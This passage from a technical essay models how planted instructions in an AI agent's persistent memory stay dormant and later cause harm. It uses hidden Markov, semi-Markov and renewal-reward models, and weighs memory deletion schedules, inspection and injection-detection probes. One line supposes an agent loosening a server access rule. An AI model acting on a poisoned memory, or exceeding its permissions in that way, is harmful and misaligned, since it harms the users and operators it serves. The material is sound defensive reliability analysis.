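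They also tested both models on synthetic data, for which they knew the true reliability. In one data set, a hidden state persisted from each task to the next with probability 0.90. In the other, outcomes were independent.

| Synthetic data | Model | Error in estimated reliability | Interval width | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent | Hidden-state | 0.0006 | 0.1621 | −716.73 |
| Dependent | Independent | 0.0075 | 0.0244 | −737.65 |
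| Independent | Hidden-state | 0.0217 | 0.1457 | −718.23 |
| Independent | Independent | 0.0080 | 0.0257 | −717.93 |

The test shows that the method can detect strong dependence. The hidden-state model's score was better by about 21 units on the dependent synthetic data, compared with 0.21 on the real data from Claude's reasoning. Judging by the scores, the synthetic test set was probably about ten times as large, but even a tenth of its gain would be about 2 units.

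However, the hidden-state model's interval was still 0.1457 wide on data with no dependence, about 90% of its width on the dependent data and nearly six times the width of the independent model's interval. Most of the width therefore seems to come from the model's flexibility rather than from dependence in the data. The model has to estimate a success rate for each combination of state and benchmark, the chances of moving between states, and the state in which the conversation ended.

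The errors do not show overconfidence either. On the dependent data, the independent model's error was 0.0075, and its interval extended about 0.012 on each side of the estimate, so it probably still contained the true value. The hidden-state model's error was 0.0006, much smaller than the typical error of about 0.03 that an interval 0.16 wide implies. Either its estimate was this close by chance, or its interval was much wider than necessary. To show overconfidence, researchers would have to repeat the test many times and count how often each model's 95% interval contains the true value.

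The fitted states for Claude also match its overall results poorly. In the long run, a chain with the probabilities in the earlier table would spend only about half its time in state 1 and succeed at about 69% of tasks, but the estimated reliability was 89%, even after the full shuffle. This may be because the data contain too few stretches of poor performance to determine how long they last.

Extra hidden states are hard to interpret. *Overfitting hidden Markov models with an unknown number of states* (2016) notes that if a model has more states than the real process, infinitely many parameter values describe that process equally well. In *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models* (2017), Pohle, Langrock and colleagues simulated processes with two real states and some feature that the basic model leaves out, such as outliers or differences between individuals. Standard selection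 criteria often chose three or more states because the extra states captured the missing feature. Even when the basic model was correct, AIC, a criterion designed to favour good predictions, chose too many states in 63 of 100 runs.

In the reasoning conversation, the order of the questions could be one such feature. RACE-H asks several questions about each passage, so a difficult passage could cause several failures in a row without any change in the agent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured this effect on Anthropic models and found that grouping questions by passage increased the standard error by a factor of only 1.10 on RACE-H, compared with 3.05 on DROP, another reading test. To tell a difficult passage from a contaminated conversation, researchers could ask the same questions in the same order but start a new conversation for each one.

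There is still good reason to expect overconfidence from assuming independence when outcomes depend on each other. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, analysed a nuclear plant's safety-protection system and found that assuming independence could make an assessment extremely optimistic. They specify how much an assessor doubts independence and calculate a cautious bound without choosing a particular hidden-state model. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that the effect of assuming independence ranges from almost nothing to too large to ignore. The conversations with Claude and GPT-5.2 do not establish where AI agents fall in this range.

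Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues describe their experiment as a proof of concept and warn against treating it as direct evidence of what happens when context accumulates in real use. Their hidden states are statistical constructs, not known conditions inside the models, and they do not claim that three is the true number of states. Their hidden-state model assumes that the tasks a user brings do not depend on the hidden state, although users may change what they ask after a failure. In a later paper, *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026), co-author Zhao lists hidden-state models as one of several candidates and leaves a full reliability framework for agents to future research.

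### Carrying the state into the next session

The model by Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues lets dependence build up within a conversation but removes it when a new one begins. For the next task in the same conversation, the calculation starts from the filtered probability of each state. For a new conversation, it starts with every state equally likely. They justify these equal starting probabilities partly by noting that the starting state matters less as a conversation gets longer.

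In the running example, equal starting probabilities would greatly overstate the risk if every episode were a new session. Each episode would start with a 50% chance of contaminated memory and so have a 5% chance of harm, about 50 times the long-run average. An assessor could choose better starting probabilities, but a fixed set would still ignore what the agent kept from its last session.

For an agent with persistent memory, the next session should start from the probabilities at the end of the last one, adjusted for what the agent wrote and what anyone deleted. Let b(s) be the filtered probability that the last session ended in state s, and let H(s, s′) be the probability that the next session starts in state s′ if the last one ended in s. The starting probability of each state is then

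ρ(s′) = Σ b(s) H(s, s′),

where the sum runs over all states s. If nothing relevant survives between sessions, every row of H is the same, and the last session makes no difference. If everything survives unchanged, the next session starts with exactly the probabilities that the last one ended with.

Suppose that at the end of a session, the filter gives a 30% chance that the agent's conversation contains a planted instruction. The agent's stored memory was clean beforehand, and the agent saves such an instruction 20% of the time. The next session starts with a 6% chance of contaminated memory. If the operator deletes everything the agent saved in that session, and this removes every trace of the instruction 90% of the time, the chance falls to 0.6%.

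If the stored memory might have been contaminated before the session, the model has to track the conversation and the memory separately. A clean conversation can end while a contaminated record remains in storage, and the next session may retrieve it. The conversation and the memory can each be clean or contaminated, so the model has four states.

The assessor also has to estimate H from what happens between sessions, because tasks within a conversation give no information about what the agent will save or what a deletion will miss. With three states, H adds six probabilities to the six already needed for movement within a session. The assessor has to join all of an agent's sessions into one sequence to use outcomes from later sessions, because fitting each session separately would discard the dependence between them.

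### Change points, past outcomes and memory inspection

Two simpler kinds of model may fit some agents better. A change-point model assumes that performance stays constant until it changes abruptly. It suits events such as replacing the model that manages an agent's memory, and can also describe contamination that never clears. If the memory can clear and become contaminated again, a change-point model needs a new change for each switch. Engineers use a related hidden Markov model for wear that cannot reverse. *Hidden Markov Model-Based Remaining Useful Life Estimation of Rolling Bearings* (2026) models a bearing as healthy, degraded or critical, and the bearing can only stay in its state or move to the next.

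An autoregressive model makes the chance of success depend directly on earlier outcomes. This is appropriate if mistakes themselves cause later mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that language models make more errors when their context contains their own earlier errors, and that showing them only their most recent turns improves performance. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect disappears when language models use a thinking mode, so an autoregressive model may suit the same language model in some settings but not others. Like the chains based on past outcomes, an autoregressive model cannot predict the first harm from contaminated memory.

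Engineers who use hidden Markov models often have a better signal than failures alone. In *Hidden Markov Model for the detection of a degraded operating mode*, Baysse, Gégout-Petit and colleagues (2012) infer the condition of a cooling system in optical equipment from how long it takes to cool down. They can then recommend maintenance before the equipment fails, although they tested the method only on simulated data. An agent's operator could inspect the stored memory directly, or check items when the agent retrieves them, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues' monitor does.

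Inspection is imperfect too. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* cites a result in which the best models scored only about 55% at noticing that a memory was no longer valid. Suppose an inspection finds 55% of contaminated memories and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. For the agent with a 20% chance of contamination from a suspicious document, a flag raises the chance to 93%. A clear result lowers it to 10%, while one harmless episode lowers it only to 18%. It would take about seven harmless episodes to lower the chance as much as one clear result does, and the operator can inspect the memory before the agent does any further work.

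The starting probability still matters. After a long harmless run, a flag from the same inspection raises the chance of contamination only from 0.092% to about 5%, so most flags on such agents would be false alarms, though they could still justify a closer check. Repeating the inspection with the same tool may add little, because a tool that misses a record once will probably miss it again.

Inspection also makes the hidden-state model easier to fit. Pohle and colleagues point out that choosing the number of states is not a problem when modellers have training data with known states. An operator who thoroughly inspects a sample of memories can define the clean and contaminated states in advance and estimate the chance of harm in each, rather than relying on fitted states that may not correspond to anything real.

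The definition of the hidden state has to cover everything that can affect later episodes. *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) lists an incomplete or wrong set of states as one source of error in filtering. If a filter treats an agent as safe whenever its memory is clean, it will give a low probability of harm even if the agent has loosened an access rule on a server.

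## Long delays between cause and harm

Contaminated memory can take a long time to cause harm, and the harm can take a long time to be noticed. For example, an agent might save a false bank account number for a supplier in January and pay an invoice into that account in March, and the supplier might complain in June. The record is dormant for two months, and another three months pass between the harmful payment and its visible consequence.

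The operator can still prevent the harm during dormancy by finding the record, but by the time the lag begins, the first harm has happened and the agent may repeat it. Cleaning the agent's memory right after its first harm prevents most of the harms in a cluster, but the operator can do this only if they hear about that harm at once. In the running example, if the operator learns of the first harm 50 episodes late, the agent causes about four more.

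### Memoryless waiting times

An ordinary Markov chain can represent only memoryless delays, in which the time already spent waiting has no effect on the time that remains. If a dormant record meets its trigger with probability p each day, the chance that it is still dormant after t days is (1 − p)^t. A record that has already been dormant for s days has the same chance of lasting another t days. Delays are also memoryless in continuous time. Grabski (2016), in *Concept of Semi-Markov Process*, proves that a Markov process leaves each state after an exponentially distributed time, so the chance of staying longer than t is e^(−λt) for some constant rate λ.

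Real triggers often depend on a date. An agent might save a false tax rule while preparing one year's tax return and use it only when preparing the next. Three hundred days after the agent saves the rule, the trigger is 65 days away, but a Markov chain with an average wait of 365 days still gives an expected wait of 365 more days.

The table compares three delays that all average 365 days. Each figure is the chance that the trigger arrives in that period if it has not arrived earlier. In the second delay, the trigger arrives after four consecutive stages, each with a memoryless wait averaging about 91 days. For example, a supplier might have to win a contract, deliver, send an invoice and have it approved before the agent makes a payment.

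| Delay | Days 1–90 | Days 91–180 | Days 181–270 | Days 271–360 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 22% | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| Four equal stages | 1.8% | 12% | 24% | 32% |
| Fixed annual task | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the delay before the trigger is exponential with a mean of 365 days, a 90-day trial that starts when the agent writes the record has a 1 − e^(−90/365), or 22%, chance of including the trigger. If the delay consists of four equal exponential stages with the same total mean, the chance that all four finish within 90 days is 1 − e^(−x)(1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6), where x = 4 × 90/365, or 1.8%. With the fixed annual task, the trigger arrives on day 365, after four consecutive 90-day trials have ended without it.

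If the agent writes the record during the annual task, the trigger is a year away and a 90-day trial never includes it. If the agent writes it on a random day instead, the wait can be anything up to 365 days, and the trial includes the trigger about 25% of the time.

### Semi-Markov and Markov renewal processes

A semi-Markov process moves between states like a Markov chain, but the time it spends in each state can follow any distribution. Fox's *Semi-Markov Processes* (1968), a RAND Corporation primer, describes it as a union of Markov chains and renewal processes. According to Grabski, Lévy, Smith and Takács introduced the idea independently in 1954 and 1955.

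The process has two sources of randomness: where it goes next and how long it takes to get there. The kernel combines them:

Q_ij(t) = P(the next state is j and the stay lasts at most t, given that the current state is i) = p_ij × F_ij(t).

Here p_ij is the probability that state j follows state i, and F_ij(t) is the probability that the stay in i lasts at most t, given that j comes next. The length of a stay can depend on both the present state and the next one (Çinlar, 2016, *Markov renewal theory*). The sequence of states visited and the length of each stay form a Markov renewal process. The semi-Markov process contains the same information, expressed as the state at each moment.

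In a semi-Markov process, the Markov property holds only at the moments when the state changes. Between changes, the time already spent in a state can affect what happens next. An ordinary continuous-time Markov process is the special case in which the time spent in each state is exponentially distributed, with a rate that does not depend on the next state. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Semi-Markov process* notes that if every stay has the same fixed length, the process is a discrete-time Markov chain.

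Suppose the agent in the running example completes one episode a day, so that a contaminated record disappears with probability 0.01 per day. Its only trigger is an annual task 365 days away. From the dormant state, the process can go to two others:

- Triggered: p = 0.99^365, or about 2.6%, and the stay always lasts 365 days.
- Cleared: p is about 97.4%, and most stays are much shorter. About 60% of all records disappear within 90 days.

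The longer a record survives, the more dangerous it becomes, because it is more likely to reach the trigger. The chance is 2.6% when the agent writes the record, 6% if the record survives 90 days and 52% if it survives 300. In a Markov chain with a single dormant state, the chance would stay at 2.6%.

The distribution of the delay also affects how likely harm is. With the same 365-day average and the same clearing rate, the record survives until its trigger about 22% of the time if the delay is memoryless, 7.5% if it has four equal stages, and 2.6% if it is fixed. Harm is most likely with the memoryless delay because many triggers arrive early, before the record is cleared. An assessor who models an annual trigger using a Markov chain with a memoryless delay can therefore overestimate the total harm and greatly overestimate what a short trial can detect.

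### A renewal model of dependent software runs

Software engineers adopted these processes to study failures that come in groups. In *Failure correlation in software reliability models*, Goseva-Popstojanova and Trivedi (2000) built a Markov renewal model of successive runs of a program. *Effects of Failure Correlation on Software in Operation* applies their model to software in everyday use. They give several reasons why runs may depend on each other: similar inputs tend to arrive close together, a failure may damage the program's internal state, and a restart may not repair it. The last two resemble what happens when an agent keeps contaminated memory.

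They build the model in two steps. The first is the two-state chain described earlier, in which a run fails with probability a after a success and b after a failure. The second adds the time each run takes. The basic model makes three assumptions:

- The outcome of a run depends only on the outcome of the run before it.
- The probabilities a and b do not change over time.
- Run times have the same distribution for successes and failures.

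The correlation between successive outcomes is b − a. It is zero when runs are independent, positive when failures cluster, and negative when a failure makes another less likely in the next run.

Suppose a is 0.001 and b is 0.5. After a failure, the next run fails half the time. Otherwise, the next failure comes after about 1,000 runs on average. Failures are therefore 501 runs apart on average, although intervals near 501 are uncommon. If runs average ten minutes, the mean time between failures is about 84 hours.

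If run times are exponentially distributed, the time between failures follows a mixture of two exponential distributions, one for short gaps within a cluster and one for long gaps between clusters. When a equals b, the mixture reduces to a single exponential distribution and failures follow a Poisson process, the standard model in software reliability.

Goseva-Popstojanova and Trivedi conclude that assuming independence gives optimistic estimates when failures cluster. This is compatible with the earlier result that the independent formula overestimates the chance of a first harm, because the two comparisons hold different quantities fixed. Their comparison fixes a, the risk of failure after a success. With a at 0.001, an independent model predicts 1,000 runs between failures instead of 501. The earlier result fixes the average failure rate, which is about 0.002. An independent model with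 that rate gets the interval right but puts the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 runs at 86%, when it is really 63%.

Like the earlier chains based on outcomes, the model has no state for a record that goes unused through hundreds of successful runs. To represent this dormancy, an assessor would keep the mathematics but define the states by the condition of the memory. Goseva-Popstojanova and Trivedi allow for more states, such as maintenance or idle periods, and for different run times after success and failure.

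### Several types of failure

*Modeling and analysis of correlated software failures of multiple types* (Dai, Xie and Poh, 2005) extended the model to several types of failure, with or without repair. Dai's doctoral thesis, *Reliability Models and Analyses of the Computing Systems* (2003), gives the example of a system that keeps copies of the same files on several servers. If a failure destroys some of the copies, the system continues to work but is more likely to fail completely in the next run. Dai calls the partial failure Type B and a complete failure Type A.

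In his numerical illustration, the chance of a Type A failure is 0.1 after a successful run and 0.2 after a Type B failure. Over many runs, 33% succeed, 52% end in a Type B failure and 15% end in a Type A failure. For an agent, a Type B failure could be an episode in which it saves a bad record but causes no harm, and a Type A failure could be an episode that causes harm. The model would then include contamination as a warning stage, but an operator could use the warning only by detecting such contamination when it happens.

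In the version with repair, developers fix the underlying fault after each Type A failure, and the transition probabilities change only then. An assessor could use this version for an agent whose operator cleans its memory after each known harm, but would need a new set of probabilities for each period between cleanings.

Neither model came with a method for estimating its parameters from data. The 2000 paper explicitly excludes inference and prediction. Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill point out that neither study tested its model on real software. Their own 2009 experiments covered only the sequence of outcomes and left run times to future work.

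### Replacing a delay with stages

An assessor can turn a semi-Markov model back into an ordinary Markov chain by splitting a state into stages. In the four-stage example, "dormant" becomes dormant 1, dormant 2, dormant 3 and dormant 4, each with its own memoryless wait. The chain is Markov because the stage records how far the delay has progressed. Delays built from memoryless stages have phase-type distributions, and the matrix methods described earlier work on them without change.

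Adding stages makes the delay vary less. With k equal stages, the standard deviation of a 365-day delay is 365/√k days, which is 183 days with four stages, 91 with 16 and 37 with 100. To reduce it to a week, the assessor would need about 2,700 stages. A chain that moves once a day can reproduce a fixed date exactly with only 365 states, which count down one day at a time.

Dividing the delay into equal stages adds states to the model but few parameters, because the assessor chooses only the average delay and the number of stages. The stages don't have to correspond to anything real, and if they don't, nobody can observe which stage a record has reached. The operator has to infer it from the record's age.

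The number of states grows quickly when several records can be dormant at once. If each of five records can be absent or in one of four stages, there are 5^5, or 3,125, combinations. If the records are interchangeable, the assessor only needs to know how many are in each stage, which leaves 126 combinations. *Discrete-Event Systems and Generalized Semi-Markov Processes* (Haas, 2020) describes an alternative for simulation, the generalised semi-Markov process. Each possible event has its own clock, and the event whose clock runs out first causes the next change of state. This suits an agent with several dormant records, because each record can have its own trigger date and the assessor does not have to divide the delays into stages.

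### Harms that have not appeared yet

When a trial ends before the trigger arrives, the tester knows only that the delay is longer than the trial. Statisticians call such an observation censored. By itself, it is evidence only about the period observed.

Suppose a tester plants a record in 100 agents and watches them for 90 days. The delay has four equal stages and averages 365 days, and two agents meet their trigger. The tester could make three different mistakes:

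- Counting the other 98 agents as safe gives a risk of 2%, although every one of them will eventually meet its trigger if the record stays in memory.
- Leaving them out gives an average delay of less than 90 days, because only delays shorter than the trial remain.
- Including them as censored but assuming a memoryless delay gives about 9,000 days of observation for two triggers, or an average of 4,500 days. The predicted chance of a trigger within a year is then 8%, while the true chance is 57%.

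The third tester handles the censoring correctly but is still wrong, because the data do not show how the hazard changes after day 90. Without an assumption about the shape of the delay distribution, the trial supports only the claim that about 98% of records are still dormant after 90 days.

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) treats a related problem as survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies times until an event. It measures how many responses to a prompt a language model generates before an unsafe one appears. If the responses are independent and identically distributed, this number has a geometric distribution, which is memoryless. Because many prompts produce no unsafe response before sampling stops, a model trained to predict the number may be biased. The paper therefore calibrates a lower bound on the number instead of relying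 on the prediction. A similar bound would suit a claim about dormancy, but for an agent that carries state forward, it would have to count episodes or days instead of responses.

The reason observation ends also matters. If an operator withdraws agents that behave strangely, those agents may have been closest to causing harm, and the remaining data will make delays look longer than they are. A tester who treats deleted records as censored estimates how long the delay would be if nobody deleted anything. That estimate is useful for comparing safeguards but overstates the harm in actual use.

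The lag between act and consequence also censors the data. Suppose a fleet of agents commits ten harmful acts a month, which take an average of three months to come to light, with exponentially distributed lags. After six months, the operator knows about 34 of the 60 acts. The known acts fall from about eight in the first month to one or two in the last, even though the rate of harmful acts never changed. An operator who had introduced a safeguard halfway through could easily mistake this decline for the safeguard's effect. Insurers allow for such delays by estimating losses that have occurred but that nobody has reported yet.

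### Averages and long tails

Some delays vary more than a memoryless delay with the same average. Suppose 90% of planted records have an average delay of ten days because they concern routine work, and the other 10% have an average delay of 1,000 days because they concern something rare. Within each group, the delay is memoryless. The overall average is 109 days, and the rare records account for 100 of those days.

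In a 90-day trial, about 91% of the records meet their trigger, after ten days on average. Allowing for censoring but assuming a single memoryless delay raises the estimated average only to 19 days. If that estimate were right, fewer than one record in 100 would still be dormant at the end of the trial. In fact about nine in 100 are, and the tester has learned almost nothing about their remaining wait, which will average another 1,000 days.

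If the tail is even longer, the delay may have no finite average. Suppose the chance that a record is still dormant after t days is 10/t, for any t above ten. If the tester counts delays that outlast the observation period as ending when it ends, the average is 32 days after a 90-day trial, 46 after a year and 69 after ten years, and it keeps growing with longer observation. A model with a finite number of stages cannot reproduce such a tail indefinitely, because every phase-type distribution eventually falls off exponentially.

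It is safer for testers to report the share of records still dormant after 30, 90 and 365 days, up to the longest period they observed. An operator can use these figures directly, for example to decide how old a record can get before someone has to check it.

### What is known about delays in agents

The best available data come from Yang and colleagues, who planted an instruction and measured the rate of harm as more tasks passed. Their benchmark measures delay in tasks rather than days, and it runs the tasks one after another, so it cannot show how long the same sequence would take in an office. The 31 sequences that mix different kinds of work average 22 tasks each, and only the longer ones contribute to the results beyond 30 tasks. A semi-Markov model requires the time to the first harm in each sequence, but the published results give the share of tasks with harm at each number of tasks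 after the planting.

The type of task matters as much as the distance. In four of the five memory systems, the planted instruction also caused harm in types of task it did not target, but less often. Agents retrieved it less often in those tasks, but the larger difference was that they were less likely to act on it after retrieving it. How long a planted instruction stays dormant therefore depends largely on when the user next asks for the type of task it targets.

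A record also stays dormant for long only if unrelated tasks very rarely activate it. In the earlier figures from Pulipaka and colleagues, GPT-5.4 retrieved and used a planted memory about actions in about 2% of unrelated tasks. If an agent did one unrelated task a day, each with an independent 2% chance of activating the record, 84% of such records would cause harm within 90 days, regardless of when the annual task took place. At 0.01% per task, fewer than 1% would. A benchmark with a few hundred unrelated tasks cannot reliably measure a rate as low as 0.01%, but the difference between 2% and 0.01% determines whether harm takes weeks or a year.

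The delay often depends more on the user's calendar than on the agent. Invoices may come monthly, board reports quarterly and tax returns annually, so the same contaminated agent would stay dormant for a different length of time in each job. An operator who knows the calendar can use the actual dates instead of fitting a distribution. Contamination can still happen at any time, so the delay remains random even when the trigger date is certain.

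Many harms can also occur at once when agents' triggers fall on the same dates. If 100 contaminated agents each had an independent, memoryless trigger with an average delay of 365 days, the operator would see about one trigger every four days at first and could learn from the early ones. If the trigger is instead preparing a tax return, and all 100 agents do this in the same week, the operator may get no warning until most of them have already caused harm.

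No study cited here gives the distribution of dormancy periods for contaminated records in agents in ordinary use. To estimate it, operators would need the date an agent wrote each contaminated record, the dates of later related tasks, and the date of the first harm, deletion or end of observation. They would also need these dates for records that never caused harm. Incident reports leave those records out, and reports collected soon after a product's launch can contain only short delays.

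Detecting a malicious document when the agent first reads it does not depend on any of these dates. Pulipaka and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activations, to recognise injected content. The best probes ranked a random injected example above a random clean one 93% to 99% of the time. Operators who use a model only through a provider's interface usually cannot see its activations. A probe for injected content may also miss records that became wrong by accident.

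## Resets as renewal points

An operator who cannot tell whether an agent's memory is contaminated can still delete it on a schedule. A reset is any action that deletes or restores stored state, and it is a renewal point if nothing relevant survives it. The episodes between one renewal point and the next form a cycle. An episode can make later ones in the same cycle more dangerous, but the cycles are independent of each other, so an assessor can use the formula for independent episodes by counting cycles instead.

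### Harms per cycle

The main result for such cycles is the renewal-reward theorem:

long-run harm rate = expected harms per cycle / expected episodes per cycle.

Vlasiou (2014), in *Renewal Processes with Costs and Rewards*, proves the renewal reward theorem by writing the total cost per unit of time as the average cost per cycle multiplied by the number of cycles per unit of time. By the law of large numbers, each factor converges to its long-run value. The cost of a cycle may depend on its length, but the cycles must be independent of each other and follow the same distribution, so the theorem does not apply if attackers learn from one cycle to the next. Only the first cycle may follow a different distribution, which allows for an agent that starts with notes imported from elsewhere.

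In this section, the memory in the running example never clears by itself, and the operator deletes all stored state every T episodes. If w is the rate of contamination, here 0.0001 per episode, the chance that memory is contaminated t episodes after a deletion is about 1 − e^(−wt). Averaging this over a cycle gives

contaminated share = 1 − (1 − e^(−wT)) / (wT).

The share of contaminated episodes is about 4.8% for T = 1,000 and 0.5% for T = 100. One contaminated episode in ten causes harm, so the agent causes about 4.8 harms per 1,000 episodes in the first case and 0.5 in the second. When wT is small, the share is close to wT/2, because contamination arrives halfway through the cycle on average.

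| Full deletion | Expected harms in 1,000 episodes | Chance of at least one harm in 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Every 1,000 episodes | 4.8 | 9.4% |
| Every 100 episodes | 0.5 | 8.6% |
| Every 10 episodes | under 0.05 | 3.4% |
| After every episode | 0 | 0% |

Deleting the memory every 100 episodes instead of every 1,000 prevents about 90% of the harms but hardly changes the chance that at least one occurs. Contaminated memory causes its first harm after about ten episodes, usually long before the next deletion. If the first harm does nearly all the damage, as with a leaked trade secret, the memory has to be deleted more often than every ten episodes or so to help much. The zero in the last row depends on the example's rule that contamination can only cause harm in later episodes.

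With a deletion every 100 episodes, each cycle has about a 0.9% chance of containing a harm. Over 5,000 episodes, or 50 cycles, the chance of at least one harm is 1 − 0.991^50, or about 36%. An assessor who applied the formula to single episodes at the same average rate would get more than 90%.

The theorem also covers cycles of varying length. Vlasiou's standard example is a machine part that engineers replace when it fails or reaches a set age. Similarly, an operator could delete an agent's memory right after any harm, or after 1,000 episodes without one. If the operator notices every harm immediately, a cycle contains a harm with probability 9.4% and lasts about 953 episodes on average. This gives 0.1 harms per 1,000 episodes instead of 4.8.

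Irregular deletion schedules leave more episodes contaminated than regular ones with the same average interval. If half of the intervals last 100 episodes and half last 1,900, the average is still 1,000, but the contaminated share rises from 4.8% to 8.5% because most episodes fall within the long intervals (the inspection paradox). If deletions come at random with a constant chance of 0.001 per episode, the share is 9.1%. The spontaneous clearing in the original running example is also random, with an average wait of 100 episodes, so it leaves about 1% of episodes contaminated, twice as many as a deletion every 100 episodes would.

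### Hidden failures in standby equipment

Safety engineers use the same formula for equipment that sits idle until someone needs it. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, describe a storage tank with a separate shutdown system that prevents overfilling if the normal controls fail. A fault in the shutdown system can stay hidden until the tank starts to overfill or someone runs a test. If the equipment fails at a constant rate λ and engineers test it at intervals of τ, the average probability that it is out of order is

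1 − (1 − e^(−λτ)) / (λτ) ≈ λτ/2.

A component with two failures per million hours and a yearly test has an average probability of failure on demand of about 0.9%. Lundteigen and Rausand note that this figure is a long-run average only if the equipment is as good as new after every test. The same condition makes a deletion a renewal point.

Their method also estimates how long a fault has lasted when a test finds it, which for a single component is about half the test interval. If the operator of the invented agent finds contamination at the end of a 1,000-episode cycle, about 500 episodes have therefore run with contaminated memory, and about 50 of those have caused harm. An operator who deletes the memory without keeping a copy to inspect would not know that those episodes need review.

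Lundteigen and Rausand apply the formula to equipment that is needed less than once a year, so a yearly test has a good chance of finding a fault before the equipment is needed. The contaminated agent, by contrast, causes harm about once every ten episodes. The formula gives the correct average number of harms for the agent, but a low contaminated share does not mean that deletion usually happens before the agent causes harm.

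### Software rejuvenation

Software that runs for a long time can deteriorate as errors build up in its internal state, even if nobody changes its code. In *Software rejuvenation*, Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995) proposed stopping such programs in an orderly way and restarting them in a clean state before they fail. They described the method's use in AT&T's system for collecting billing data.

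Their model has four states, which Rinsaka and Dohi, in *Behavioral Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Software System with Rejuvenation*, set out as follows:

- Robust: the program works normally.
- Failure-probable: it still works but has deteriorated and may fail.
- Failed: it has stopped, and recovery returns it to the robust state.
- Rejuvenating: the operator is restarting it, which also returns it to the robust state.

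For an agent, the first two states correspond to clean and contaminated memory. The share of time the program is available equals its expected working time per cycle divided by the expected cycle length, again by the renewal-reward theorem. However, a crash stops the program and leads to recovery, while a harmful episode may go unnoticed and leave the agent running with contaminated memory. The model therefore fits an agent only if its operator notices each harm and cleans the memory.

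In the original model, all waiting times are memoryless, including the wait for a restart. Garg, Telek and colleagues (1995), in *Analysis of software rejuvenation using Markov regenerative stochastic petri net*, replaced this with restarts at fixed intervals and derived the interval that minimises downtime. Dohi, Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi, in *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation*, used a semi-Markov process, so the time to failure can follow any distribution. Let F(t) be the probability that the program fails within time t of entering the failure-probable state, and suppose the operator restarts it at t if it has not yet failed. Then

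cost per unit of time = [F(t) × cost of a failure + (1 − F(t)) × cost of a restart] / expected cycle length.

Restarting later means fewer restarts but more failures. Dohi and colleagues prove that waiting for a finite time before restarting can be best only if the failure rate rises the longer the program stays in the failure-probable state. If the rate is constant or falling, the operator should restart at once or never. With a constant rate, the program is no closer to failure after an hour's wait, so the operator faces the same choice as before.

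Once the hypothetical agent's memory is contaminated, its hazard is constant. An operator who knows about the contamination should therefore delete the memory immediately, unless the loss from deleting it would outweigh the harms prevented. Waiting makes sense only if the hazard rises later, for example when the trigger is a task known to occur once a year.

Dohi and colleagues assume that the operator can see when the program enters the failure-probable state. Operators of agents usually cannot see contamination, so they have to count from the last deletion. The expected harm per episode does rise from that point, because contamination becomes more likely as the cycle goes on. If a deletion costs c, a harm costs h and a contaminated episode causes harm with probability b, the cost per episode is roughly

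c/T + hbwT/2,

which is lowest when T = √(2c / (hbw)).

Suppose a deletion costs £50, mostly in work to rebuild useful notes, and a harm costs £1,000. The best interval is then √(100 / 0.01), or 100 episodes. Deletions and harms each cost about £500 per 1,000 episodes, for a total of £1,000. Deleting either every ten episodes or every 1,000 raises the total to about £5,000.

Because of the square root, the schedule is not very sensitive to errors in w, which is hard to estimate. If contamination were four times as likely as estimated, the best interval would be 50 episodes, and an operator who kept to 100 would incur only about 25% more total loss than necessary. The calculation treats harm as a loss that adds up, so it is unsuitable for a harm that the operator cannot tolerate even once.

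Dohi and colleagues also developed a way to estimate the best restart time directly from observed failures, without assuming a distribution for the failure times. In their simulations, the estimate fluctuated until they had about 50 failure times. Few operators would accept 50 harms from an agent in order to set its restart schedule, so they would probably have to rely on assumed values and check how much the restart time changes when those values change.

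Dohi and colleagues write that in many cases, repair after a failure probably does not make the program as good as new, so in a second model they add a restart after every repair. For an agent, reversing a mistaken payment would be the repair, and deleting the false account number that caused it would be the restart.

### Deletions that miss something

If each deletion misses existing contamination one time in five, then with T = 1,000 about 2.3% of cycles start contaminated, and the contaminated share rises from 4.8% to about 7.0%. With T = 100, the share rises from 0.5% to about 0.75%. The share grows by about half in both cases, so deleting more often still lowers it.

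This assumes that every deletion has a fresh 80% chance of removing the contamination. If one contamination in five instead lies somewhere that deletion never reaches, such as a shared folder, repeated deletions will never remove it. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, make the same distinction for standby equipment, between faults that a test can reveal and faults that it cannot. The second kind can stay hidden for the equipment's whole life unless someone needs the equipment or overhauls it completely. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, point out that a standard equation in the safety standard IEC 61508 assumes that tests reveal all hidden faults.

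In the running example, contamination that deletion cannot remove would arise at a rate of 0.00002 per episode. After 10,000 episodes, 18% of agents would have it, and after 50,000 episodes 63% would, however often the operator deleted the memory. The scheduled deletions would therefore no longer be renewal points. A complete rebuild of the agent, with new storage and new credentials, would be one. If the operator did this every 10,000 episodes, the average share of agents with this contamination would be 9.4%, by the same formula as before.

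Restoring a backup has a similar weakness. Huang and colleagues also consider restarting a long computation from an earlier checkpoint. For an agent, restoring a copy of memory from 100 episodes ago removes only the contamination from the last 100 episodes. The copy still contains any older contamination, so the operator would do better to restore a version that someone has checked.

### Partial repair

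Contamination that builds up gradually needs a different description, because a deletion can remove only part of it. *On the Statistical Modelling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (Lindqvist, 2006) reviews models that engineers developed for machines. A perfect repair makes a machine as good as new, so its failures form a renewal process. A minimal repair returns the machine to its condition just before it failed. In a model by Brown and Proschan, each repair is perfect with a fixed probability and otherwise minimal. A deletion that misses the contamination one time in five follows the same rule.

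In Kijima's models, the machine has a virtual age, which is the age of a never-repaired machine in the same condition. Each repair removes part of the virtual age added since the last repair in one model, and part of the total virtual age in the other.

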